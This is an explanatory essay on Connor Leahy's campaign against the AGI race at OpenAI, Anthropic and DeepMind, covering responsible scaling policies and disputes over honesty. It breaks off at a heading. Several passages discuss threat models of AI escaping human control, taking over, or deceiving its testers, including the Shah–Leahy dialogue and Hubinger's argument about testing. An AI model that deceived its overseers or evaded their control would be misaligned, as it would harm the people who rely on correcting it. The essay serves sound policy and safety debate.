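# Connor Leahy's criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for racing to AGI

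## The case for building at the frontier, and how Leahy came to oppose it

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who campaigns against the attempt to build AI that surpasses people. His main targets are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which he believes use safety as a reason to race towards a technology nobody can control. The heads of these companies agree that the technology could be catastrophic. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, as Leahy did, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But the companies hold that people who worry about the danger should be among those building the most advanced systems, while Leahy thinks that building them causes most of the danger.

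Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly as a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. All three are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, and they still compete closely. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed new models from each of them in mid-November 2026, the same week Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. He thought superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

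Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The companies' own definitions of AGI vary. Two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, defined it in *The OpenAI Mission* (2019) as automated systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 OpenAI described it as systems "generally smarter than humans", a vaguer test. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer a scale, which Fortune (2024) described as running from "emerging" (the chatbots of that time) through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The definition matters because some of the companies' promises take effect only when AGI is near, and somebody has to decide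 when that is.

### The frontier argument

The case for building the technology one fears has four premises.

1. AGI is coming anyway, whether or not any particular company works on it.
2. Safety research needs the strongest models.
3. The companies in the lead shape the industry's norms and the law.
4. A careful leader is better than a careless one.

If all four hold, people who care about safety should build at the frontier themselves. In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI set out much of this reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

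OpenAI wrote about AGI that it did not believe it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". This sentence makes two claims that need different evidence. The claim that society can't stop AGI depends on facts about governments, chips and spies. The claim that it shouldn't is a value judgment, which OpenAI defended by saying the benefits were too great to give up. A company that thinks AGI desirable would want to build it even if a halt were feasible, so inevitability can't be its whole reason. And because the sentence is about stopping development "forever", one can accept it and still favour a halt of ten or twenty years.

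The claim about safety research has the most direct support in the text. OpenAI wrote that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models," and it called the separation of safety from capabilities a false dichotomy. Its example was the step from the first GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which follow instructions. Anthropic has long given a similar reason for training large models, which is that some dangers may show up only in very capable systems. OpenAI's statement is a fair account of where the work had been done up to then, but it doesn't establish that researchers must be first to each new level of capability rather than study existing models. OpenAI also conceded that safety had to progress faster relative to capabilities than it had so far.

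Influence over norms and law is harder to document. OpenAI argued that releasing stronger and stronger systems gives the public and policymakers time to adapt and put regulation in place. It supported independent audits before release and public standards for when to stop a training run, and thought the most advanced developers might eventually have to agree to limit growth in the computing power they use. A company in the lead can adopt such measures first and hope that rivals copy them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and was still defending it in October 2026. The usual example is the responsible scaling policy, in which a company publishes rules that tie further development to safeguards and tests for danger.

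The remaining argument is that a careful developer should lead. Brockman and Sutskever said OpenAI was creating a new legal structure because it needed more capital to build safe AGI and distribute the benefits. By 2023 the company was naming two disasters that a good leader might prevent: a misaligned superintelligence, and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. It also pointed to restraints on itself. It then had a cap on investors' returns and a nonprofit board that could override commercial interests, and its Charter, the statement of principles it adopted in 2018, committed it to assist other organisations with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development.

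Plenty of people outside the companies accept this last premise in some form. *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 post by someone in the AI safety community, lists the growing chance that Anthropic will take and keep a lead as one reason for optimism. It lists as a reason for pessimism that the community has gone "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence. The two are connected, because people who need a particular company to win are badly placed to criticise it. OpenAI now puts less weight on a single good leader. Its *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one in which power is widely distributed and AI stays under human control.

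The blogger Scott Alexander was unimpressed by the promises of 2023. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* he imagined ExxonMobil issuing an excellent statement on climate change, firmly promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might feel heard but still notice that the company was drilling for oil in the meantime.

### What the argument depends on

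The argument can be illustrated with invented numbers. If one of the existing labs reaches AGI first, the risk of catastrophe is 30%. If a more careful newcomer does, the risk is 20%. Should the newcomer have an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 30% to 25%, so joining the race appears to benefit the world.

Now suppose that one more competitor makes every lab hurry, and that hurrying raises each lab's risk by a fifth. The existing labs' risk rises from 30% to 36% and the newcomer's from 20% to 24%. The average returns to 30%, which cancels the gain, although the newcomer is still by far the safest company in the field.

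| Illustrative case | Existing labs' risk | Newcomer's risk | Newcomer's chance of finishing first | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 30% | – | – | 30% |
| Newcomer joins, nobody hurries | 30% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Newcomer joins, everyone hurries | 36% | 24% | 50% | 30% |
| Same, but the newcomer seldom wins | 36% | 24% | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone hurries, but rivals copy the newcomer's safeguards | 30% | 24% | 50% | 27% |

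The last case assumes that copying would have cut the existing labs' risk from 30% to 25%, but haste raised it back to 30%. It shows why the race to the top matters so much to Anthropic's defence. If rivals copy good practice, a newcomer can cause a fair amount of haste and still leave the world safer. Otherwise, the defence depends on the newcomer being much more careful than the others and likely to win.

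Nobody has measured these quantities, and the people who estimate them are usually the ones who want to start a company. Anyone who feels more responsible than the current leaders can also make the argument. OpenAI could use it against Google, and Anthropic's founders could use it against OpenAI. Each company may have been right about its own virtues even as the race got faster.

The table also has no row in which nobody builds AGI for a long time, because its premise is that AGI is coming anyway. If governments could enforce a halt, a careful newcomer's 25% would have to be compared with the risk that remained under the halt, and it might look dreadful. Leahy's later case against the companies depends on including that option.

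### From copying OpenAI to opposing it

Leahy started out by copying OpenAI. In 2019 the company held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Leahy, then a student, set out to train a similar model from his dormitory room, and in June he announced that he had replicated it. But although his model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as many as the full GPT-2, it performed worse than the smallest version. He later admitted that his measuring code was faulty and that he had mixed test data with training data. In July he released his code and some smaller models. He planned to release the large one too, but others talked him out of it. He put it online that November, a week after OpenAI published the full GPT-2.

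In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, an online collective that wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and release the result for free. It published a large training dataset called The Pile, then a series of open models. GPT-J, released in June 2021, was the largest open model of its kind at the time. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The group reasoned, much as the companies did, that some safety research is possible only on large trained models, so somebody who cares about safety should make them available. Leahy was applying the second premise of the frontier argument, but to justify open release instead of a company's lead.

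Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture, an AI safety company, in March 2022. It was a business with three founders and five early employees (Conjecture, 2022). The launch notice, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, names backers such as Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million that year. Leahy planned to fund alignment research with products built on existing kinds of models, without pushing the state of the art. He also took a different approach to openness, making secrecy the default because he thought that work on aligning a model almost always makes it stronger. OpenAI would describe a similar link between safety and capabilities as a reason to advance both together, whereas Leahy responded to it by withholding results until he knew they were safe to share.

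In an interview from the early days of his company, Conjecture, Leahy described people working on AGI as overwhelmingly reasonable, said he was glad of Anthropic's work, and was encouraged that Altman answered his messages. By March 2023 he had signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Conjecture had also changed direction, announcing in February 2023 that it would pursue "cognitive emulation", which aimed at systems whose limits developers can predict, "not directly aligned AGIs". The programme notes for his June appearance on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), described Conjecture's focus as making AI "boundable and corrigible", meaning limited in what it can do and open to correction.

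### The objection from Leahy's own record

The same month, two anonymous critics from the AI safety community accused Leahy himself of racing. They argued that EleutherAI had mostly published work that made AI more capable, and that its alignment research was thin. They said its supporters wanted strong models more than safety, and pointed to a firm that had lent it computing power and later sold access to its models. They thought it was worse that EleutherAI had been pivotal in creating Stability AI, a company that raised $100 million and released most of its models openly. Stability's founder had recruited much of his first team from EleutherAI's chat server. The critics added that Leahy had changed his mind more than once about releasing models, and that Conjecture's investors would push it towards profit just as OpenAI's had. Citing unnamed sources, they also reported that Conjecture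 had presented itself as more focused on products to investors than to safety funders. Current and former staff told one commenter the opposite, that Leahy was very direct with investors about his motives.

Conjecture's leadership called the post a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. But it said that the decision to release small open models had real costs and benefits and was made before later research changed what was known, and that the critics themselves found Leahy's arguments for release "plausible". It also disputed their diagnosis, arguing that a few companies were deliberately building superintelligence and that anyone who cared about "the race" should oppose them and push for a ban. The critics replied that other labs' faults did not erase their concerns about Conjecture, but they also judged its contribution to the race "far less than that of OpenAI or Anthropic".

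That last judgement seems right on scale, since EleutherAI's models trailed the frontier by a wide margin. The record still counts against Leahy's judgement, and it makes it harder for him to treat good intentions gone wrong as a fault only his opponents have. It is also awkward for the frontier argument, because EleutherAI did help safety research but also helped launch a well-funded competitor that its founders had not set out to create. Academics used GPT-J to study how models store facts, for instance. Leahy now warns about safety-minded projects that speed up the field by accident, and his own is one of the better-documented cases.

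In *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) distinguished between shipping things they liked and making progress on alignment. One reader, Ben Pace, commented to praise this candour. In its 2023 reply, the company agreed outright that its research output had been weak.

In March 2026 Leahy published a second retrospective, announcing that the Conjecture project was ending and that he would become US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already been advising. He no longer builds models. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 congressional members and staff since mid-2025, and it asks them for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

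## 2023: the dispute over scaling policies and honesty

In February 2023 Leahy told TIME that the companies' models weren't getting any less alien, and that developers were just putting "a nice little mask on them with a smiley face". By the mask he meant reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI held up its work on ChatGPT, which included this method, as good safety research. In March the technology site Sifted interviewed Leahy under the headline "We are super, super fucked". In October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, to which he was invited, he warned in the Guardian that the meeting might achieve very little. He also accused the big AI companies of trying to evade oversight. He said that if people build systems more capable than themselves and don't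 control them, "the future belongs to them, not us".

### The dialogue with Rohin Shah

Leahy, then chief executive of Conjecture, had explained his pessimism more carefully in December 2022, in a written conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Olivia Jimenez (2023) published the exchange in May as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. When the moderator asked how likely AI was to get out of control and disempower humanity, Leahy said 90% and Shah said less than 50%.

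They agreed on more than a reader might guess from those numbers. Shah accepted that AI systems will get better at improving themselves, that this is a runaway feedback loop, and that the goals a system learns may fail to carry over to new situations. They disagreed about whether people can supervise the systems through the dangerous period.

Shah thought an AI would have to pursue its goals about as coherently as a human does before it could take over the world, and he expected at least a year to pass between an AI becoming that coherent and being able to take over. Before and during that period, trained teams with better tools would watch the model, notice when it did something its developers didn't want, and correct it. The easiest way for training to remove the bad behaviour might then be to make the model want to behave well. Shah offered this as a plausible story, not a forecast.

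Leahy thought the gap could be much shorter. He argued that a system with GPT-4's resources and a human's coherence might already be AGI, and that by then it would be too late. He doubted that anyone could properly supervise even GPT-3. For example, he imagined a model that sometimes outputs "lilac" when it should output "violet". Shah suggested training it further on correct examples. Leahy wanted a technique that would guarantee the right word in cases nobody had checked, and said no such technique existed. Shah thought this was the wrong standard for current systems. He thought the useful test was whether developers could fix a model that behaves badly despite having the knowledge to behave well.

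Leahy also complained that Shah had left the hard part to the future, and paraphrased his argument as "in worlds where we develop the tools to solve alignment, we solve alignment". Shah was optimistic because people are trying, but Leahy answered that only about 200 people were.

Neither had evidence that could settle this. Leahy argued in part that nobody can rule out a sudden jump in capability, which is a good argument for caution but a poor one for a figure as high as 90%. Testing each model before building a stronger one makes sense if Shah is right, but if Leahy is right, the tests may find nothing until it's too late to act on them.

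### How a responsible scaling policy works

By the autumn of 2023 the companies' main answer to calls for a pause was the responsible scaling policy (RSP). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave the original definition. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then went by the name ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. An RSP sets out how capable a model its developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. It has four parts:

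1. A threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon.
2. Tests for that ability, which the company repeats as its models grow.
3. Safeguards that the company must have ready before a model crosses the threshold.
4. A pause in training or release if a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards are missing.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Paul Christiano, who ran ARC and had done much to develop the idea, described the policy's provisions in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He had earlier led the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and listed test results that would move the company up to level 3. At that level, it had to protect its models well enough that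 criminals would be unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before going past level 3, it had to publish a definition of level 4 and tests for it, with its board's approval.

The tests erred on the side of raising the alarm. Someone who had helped draft the method commented that a model passed a task even if it succeeded only one time in ten, after the testers had spent about $1,000 of computing on it. Testing was repeated with each fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms.

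But level 4, which would cover the most dangerous models, was still largely undefined. In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, a dialogue from that October, one participant called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy and declared this interest, thought the gap was sensible. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) he distinguished testing whether a model *could* do something dangerous if it tried from testing whether it *would* try. He argued that careful researchers could do the first reliably, but nobody yet knew how to do the second. An honest policy should therefore leave the second test explicitly unspecified until researchers can read a model's internal workings well enough to show that it isn't deceiving them. If companies built models capable of a takeover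 before then, the policy would stop them from scaling and push them to spend their money on that research.

Hubinger's case against campaigning for a pause was mostly practical. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to write that condition into an RSP. He thought companies would more readily promise to give up future profits than present ones. Once most of them had signed up, governments could compel the rest, which he thought governments were good at. He sympathized with people who wanted a permanent stop, but thought one was unrealistic for the time being.

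Hubinger's complaint that pause advocates had no concrete policy was fair about the six-month letter, which named no condition for resuming. It was less fair to Leahy's allies. In the same month as Hubinger's post, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and an international consortium to oversee AGI. Miotti and Wasil both worked at ControlAI, and Miotti was also at Conjecture. One reader of Hubinger's post warned that concrete requests help only if they are the right ones, and that companies under pressure for results would produce only the appearance of understanding.

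### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

About ten days after Hubinger's post, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, his co-founder at Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). It criticized supporters of RSPs more than the policies themselves.

Leahy and Alfour wrote that many safety researchers privately think AGI progress would already have stopped in a saner world, and that without a stop there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. They said these researchers consider a stop politically hopeless and fear they would lose their credibility by asking for one, so in public they support something milder, most recently the RSP. Leahy and Alfour argued that politicians who hear this conclude that experts have found an acceptable way to keep scaling, and that the companies can then use the milder policy to make a moratorium look extreme.

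Leahy and Alfour said they often encountered this last step, because people repeatedly told them they were a minority even within the safety community. They accused Dario Amodei of using Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour said Christiano's was the "loudest silence" of all, and that companies were using his RSPs to "safety-wash" scaling, that is, to make dangerous development look acceptable.

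Leahy and Alfour also thought it was no accident that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had ties to the safety community. Many of its members claimed to be playing an "inside game", in which they were careful about what they said now so that they could gain influence later. Leahy and Alfour called this lying for personal gain, and thought it had led to three companies racing. They claimed that many company leaders would say in private that AGI progress should stop, but did not say so in public because doing so would hurt their ability to race.

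They wanted everyone who believed that progress should stop to say so publicly in writing, starting with ARC and Open Philanthropy, which was then the largest funder of AI safety work. They held that people should be honest even when honesty seems to raise the risk of catastrophe, because people who think they can justify an exception by calculating the consequences usually overlook the damage dishonesty does.

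Leahy and Alfour based these claims on private conversations. They named nobody who had admitted the hidden belief to them, so readers can't check how common it was.

### The replies

Several readers objected that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. One compared it to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because that might pass. This person deceives nobody unless they misstate their preference elsewhere. The objection is right, so supporting RSPs while preferring a pause is not in itself a lie.

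The same reader thought Leahy and Alfour had stretched the word "lie" to put their opponents on the defensive, and that "mislead" would have been enough. Alfour replied with *On lies and liars*, which defines a lie as any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or the speaker's beliefs, including by omission or accident. By this definition, an honest person who repeats their group's convenient arguments can still be lying. That makes the charge easier to prove but much milder, since it no longer implies intent. The charges of "cowardice" and "personal gain" do imply motives, for which Leahy and Alfour had no good evidence. As another commenter observed, their reasoning would count any step towards an unselfish goal as personal gain.

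A more damaging reply was that many of the accused didn't hold the belief. One commenter, who was friendly with several of the accused groups, thought good RSPs could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator made them compulsory. Someone with that view can support RSPs without hiding anything. Others noted that the 10% figure was ambiguous, because the risk from not stopping immediately is very different from the risk from never stopping under any circumstances.

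Christiano replied under the post that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He linked to an essay from the week before, where he wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be "pausing immediately until we were better prepared". He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered computer chips would reduce the risk more than even very good RSPs. But he considered the current danger low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to rising risk. He also worried that a pause in the West alone might shift development to countries with laxer rules, and that developers might later catch up faster on better hardware.

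Christiano estimated that a very good, well-implemented RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A commenter found this wild and estimated that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano explained that his figure assumed international regulation, and that if alignment proved very hard, good standards would force a pause of many years. His estimate therefore can't be used to defend the policy Anthropic had adopted on its own. He also conceded that people could reasonably object to calling private companies "responsible" when they impose even a 1% risk of extinction.

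After this, the accusation that he stayed silent looks wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also doesn't fit Leahy and Alfour's accusation well. He supported RSPs and is married to Anthropic's president, which is the kind of tie they complained about. But in *We're not ready*, published that same month, he wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, and that the right total length of such pauses could plausibly be decades.

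The complaint about what politicians were hearing has better support. One commenter had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, and had the impression that many of them worried most about an AI takeover but talked about biological weapons because officials would take that more seriously. Established advocates also feared that blunt newcomers would damage everyone's efforts, which put pressure on the newcomers to keep quiet. The commenter didn't call this lying but found it worrying, and it fits Leahy and Alfour's claim that caution by some makes honesty harder for others. A weaker example involves Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. When a senator asked him what risk AGI posed, he replied "I don't know" and turned to rules that would help in any case. One commenter considered this evasive, but that judgment relied on a guess about what Matheny really believed.

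Some critics of the post feared that scientists who demanded an ideal policy would hurt their cause, as climate scientists would if they had to call for an end to capitalism. But Joe Collman pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay that people can say what would solve the problem and what they think is achievable in the same sentence. He wanted every RSP and regulatory proposal to do so. This would have had little downside for supporters of RSPs, but ARC's own proposal hadn't done it. Jimenez took a similar middle position in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. She agreed that people who don't state their beliefs make honesty harder for others, but the talk of lying and cowardice felt "off" to her, and she had more sympathy for people who work with government since moving to Washington.

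### Who would lead otherwise

Another reader disagreed with Leahy about the three companies' effect, arguing that his job would be far harder without them. Leahy regularly tells audiences that the heads of the leading AI companies acknowledge the risk of extinction. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had never existed, the reader argued, the leaders would probably be Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs might be dismissing the subject as science fiction. Someone else replied that this was the wrong comparison, because Leahy was asking the existing companies to speak plainly, and their mixed signals make his job harder than plain speech would.

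The first reader was answering a different claim. According to this reader, Leahy had also publicly wished that the three companies didn't exist. The reader's argument has some force against that wish. It applies the frontier argument's preference for careful leaders to public debate. But it assumes that less worried companies would have moved just as fast. Without the three, the field might have had worse leaders but more time, and nobody knows which would have mattered more. The argument also doesn't justify the existing companies' vagueness.

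### Whether voluntary policies could hold

Both sides already agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough. METR expected them to be insufficient, Christiano wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, and Miotti and Wasil called them inappropriate as well as insufficient. The two sides disagreed about whether voluntary policies would bring regulation closer. Christiano thought they would, because officials could copy them and critics could attack them, and said he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite. Leahy thought they gave politicians a reason to relax. In *AI #35*, Mowshowitz wrote that the policies might be groundwork for something adequate or might be a label that justified dangerous scaling.

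The early signs favoured Christiano. The biggest companies, even Meta, all published safety policies for the November summit. *On the UK Summit* welcomed this as an excellent development. But Hubinger's plan also needed governments to turn such policies into binding rules and companies to fill in the missing levels. In early 2025 a commenter on Hubinger's post noted that not even Anthropic had added its requirements for level 4, and that durable American regulation looked unlikely to arrive in time. The commenter still thought that RSPs could be "pauses done right" under international regulation, but not as voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

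## 2024 and 2025: why Leahy says the companies race, and the charge of a "suicide race"

In 2023 Leahy had mostly accused people of hiding what they believed. The next year he tried to explain why companies whose leaders feared AGI were hurrying to build it. The explanation appeared in *The Compendium* (2024), an online document for readers with no background in AI. Leahy wrote it with Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi, and has said he probably didn't contribute the most. He discussed it that November with Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. He said one of his aims was to "drive a wedge" between people who wanted AGI stopped and people who wanted to be the ones who built it. Both groups called themselves the AI safety movement, and he thought many of them hadn't noticed they disagreed.

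### Who is racing

The authors sort the people trying to build AGI into five groups, which overlap. Leahy described them to Docker roughly as follows.

| Group | What they want | Leahy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | An ideal future, which they must build AGI to bring about | Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Anthropic, many people at OpenAI |
| Big Tech | Power | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Accelerationists | New technology of every kind, as a good in itself | Libertarians |
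| Zealots | The replacement of humanity by AI | Google's co-founder Larry Page, the AI scientist Rich Sutton |
| Opportunists | Money and influence | People who used to work on blockchain |

Leahy says utopists at small companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI started the race. Big Tech then backed them, with Google supporting DeepMind, Microsoft supporting OpenAI and Amazon supporting Anthropic, and it now supplies most of the resources. Leahy called Big Tech "more evil" but also more predictable and therefore easier to regulate. The utopists worried him more, because somebody who expects AGI to bring paradise can excuse almost anything that gets there sooner. In The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), he recalled being an accelerationist himself from about 16 to 19, when he planned to build intelligence and then use it to cure every disease.

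*The Compendium* traces the race to a belief that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first. Anyone who believes this has reason to fear even a well-meaning rival and little reason to trust its promise to slow down, since the rival could gain that power by breaking it. Each company therefore speeds up, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reported an extreme example of this suspicion, a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Hassabis had planned to be an "AGI dictator". Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after its founding, so his claim is weak evidence of what Hassabis wanted, but fear of one lab's intentions is a plausible reason to start another.

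Leahy adds that people worried enough to refuse to build AGI leave these companies or never join, and someone less worried takes their place. He compares a lab leader's reassurances to those of an oil executive who plays down climate change, and gives them no weight. That seems right for reassurances, but a lab leader who says the danger is large is speaking against their own interest, so the admission should count for more. Leahy himself relies on this reasoning when he cites the 2023 extinction statement.

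A race can also arise without utopists. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first. When more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry shifts towards speed. Past a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each of them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris, the university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

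In such a race, a chief executive could sincerely warn of disaster and ask for regulation while still investing billions. Leahy partly accepts this, telling Docker that most bad things happen for systemic reasons and that racing may be rational given a company's incentives. But he also makes claims about what particular people intend, which need separate evidence.

### Safety work and rivalry between states

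*The Compendium* also claims that the companies have co-opted many efforts to make AI safe or to govern it. It says the companies undermine regulation, cut corners on safety and increasingly stoke conflict between states to justify racing.

Leahy's main example is from Washington, where he says officials hear from safety advocates that AI may kill everybody, ask whether they should ban it, and are baffled when the advocates say no. He blames an alliance around Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also compares the companies to the tobacco industry, which called for more studies and committees while it kept selling cigarettes. He thinks testing AI models can serve the same purpose.

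Safety researchers' ties to the companies deserve scrutiny, but proving co-option would require cases in which researchers changed or buried their conclusions to suit a company. Most of Leahy's examples are people who recommend milder policies than he does, and they may do so sincerely. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking was deadly, while the heads of the AI labs have publicly warned of extinction.

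Leahy overstated his case when he told Docker that no corporation actually wants regulation. OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, but Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Leahy could fairly answer that the law is mild, and that he had accused the companies of wanting to set the standards themselves.

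The charge about states targets what Amodei calls an "entente". In an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain the lead in powerful AI, partly by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. Leahy called the strategy an attempt to "gaslight and confuse and lie to the US government" so that it would join the race.

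That is an accusation about motive, and Leahy gave no evidence that Amodei disbelieves his own argument, which Amodei had published under his own name. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the same proposal in *The Hopium Wars*. He left aside whether its supporters were self-serving, apart from a remark that big tobacco and big oil had also produced creative arguments against regulation. His objection can be assessed without knowing anyone's motives. He argued that a Western sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

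### Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Leahy bases his case against Altman largely on a story about a Senate hearing. In 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Leahy told Docker that Senator Richard Blumenthal read this line back to Altman and said he assumed it referred to jobs, and that Altman said he had meant exactly that.

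The actual exchange, in May 2023, was less damning. Blumenthal said that Altman may have had jobs in mind and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs and didn't correct him. Later, another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't answered the question, and Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. So Leahy is right that Altman passed up a chance to tell senators about extinction, but he embellishes Altman's reply. Leahy believes that Altman and other chief executives choose their words to keep regulators away. That is possible, but Altman signed the public statement on extinction two weeks after the hearing, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to hide the subject.

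Leahy pays more attention to Amodei. He joked that Amodei probably isn't allowed to speak in public, because he incriminates himself whenever he does. Before a Canadian parliamentary committee on 1 December 2025, Leahy cited one such admission. Amodei had recently said that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, and Leahy thought even this was somewhat too high (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025).

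Leahy's main criticism of Amodei is that he keeps building AI. Leahy told Docker that in Amodei's place he would go to the president, admit that no company can stop the race alone, and ask for help in stopping all of them. He would also found a political party and get the unions on board. The Last Invention, which interviewed Leahy alongside the AI safety writer Nate Soares, broadcast similar advice, that a person who builds AI because the next developer would be worse should be begging the world to stop everybody. Whether a company asks for everybody to be stopped is a reasonable test of its claim that it races only because others do. Amodei's entente proposal fails this test because he was asking for democracies to win the race.

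Before Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic, several of them led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. By 2025 critics in the safety community were arguing that Anthropic's founders had sped up AI twice, first by showing how much a model improves with size alone and then by starting another well-funded competitor. The influence of GPT-3 is hard to deny, and Leahy's own EleutherAI began as an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic has a partial answer to the second charge. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only when the public already had access to comparable models. This is good evidence of restraint in 2022, but Anthropic has since released some of the strongest models available. Whether the founders brought AGI closer overall depends on how soon someone else would have made the same discoveries, which nobody can establish.

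Leahy has said much less about Hassabis personally. He counts DeepMind as one of the small utopist companies that started the race, and one whose interests have since merged with a technology giant's. Kokotajlo, not Leahy, made the "AGI dictator" accusation.

Leahy also told the committee in Canada that the companies' haste was "directly tied to an attempt to outrun legislation", and that they wanted to finish before the public and governments recognized the risk. As an example he cited social media companies, which he said had grown too fast for governments to react and then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying. He offered this explanation as his opinion. The AI companies' speed and spending are easy to document, but speed alone can't confirm the motive, because the firms in the Chicago model would hurry just as much if no legislation were coming.

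### Where the phrase "suicide race" comes from

The phrase "suicide race" is Tegmark's more than Leahy's, though someone else may have used it before him. According to an abstract, Tegmark's *Don't Look Up* (2023) already called the contest between nations a suicide race that only the superintelligence would win. Tegmark also said in a podcast interview that "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". One commenter on Madhav's *Summary the case for halting AI development* found that line pretty compelling as an answer to people who worry about China.

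In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024) replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that "an AGI race is a suicide race". The recommendation shows that the idea of a national race had reached Washington, but not whether the companies had brought it there, as Leahy would suspect.

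Leahy made the same argument himself. Speaking to Docker on the eve of that month's US election, he called the contest with China "a race to the death" and said of an AGI arms race that "the only winner is AGI". He told the Canadian committee that "there is no winning, ultimately, if superintelligence is built."

An ordinary arms race is expensive and dangerous, but the winner gets the weapon. In a suicide race, the first builder can't control what it has built, so it loses along with everyone else. Leahy argued that if China builds AGI, everybody dies, and if America races as well, everybody dies slightly sooner. He concluded that the contest isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other no matter what the other does.

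### Whether the winner has to lose

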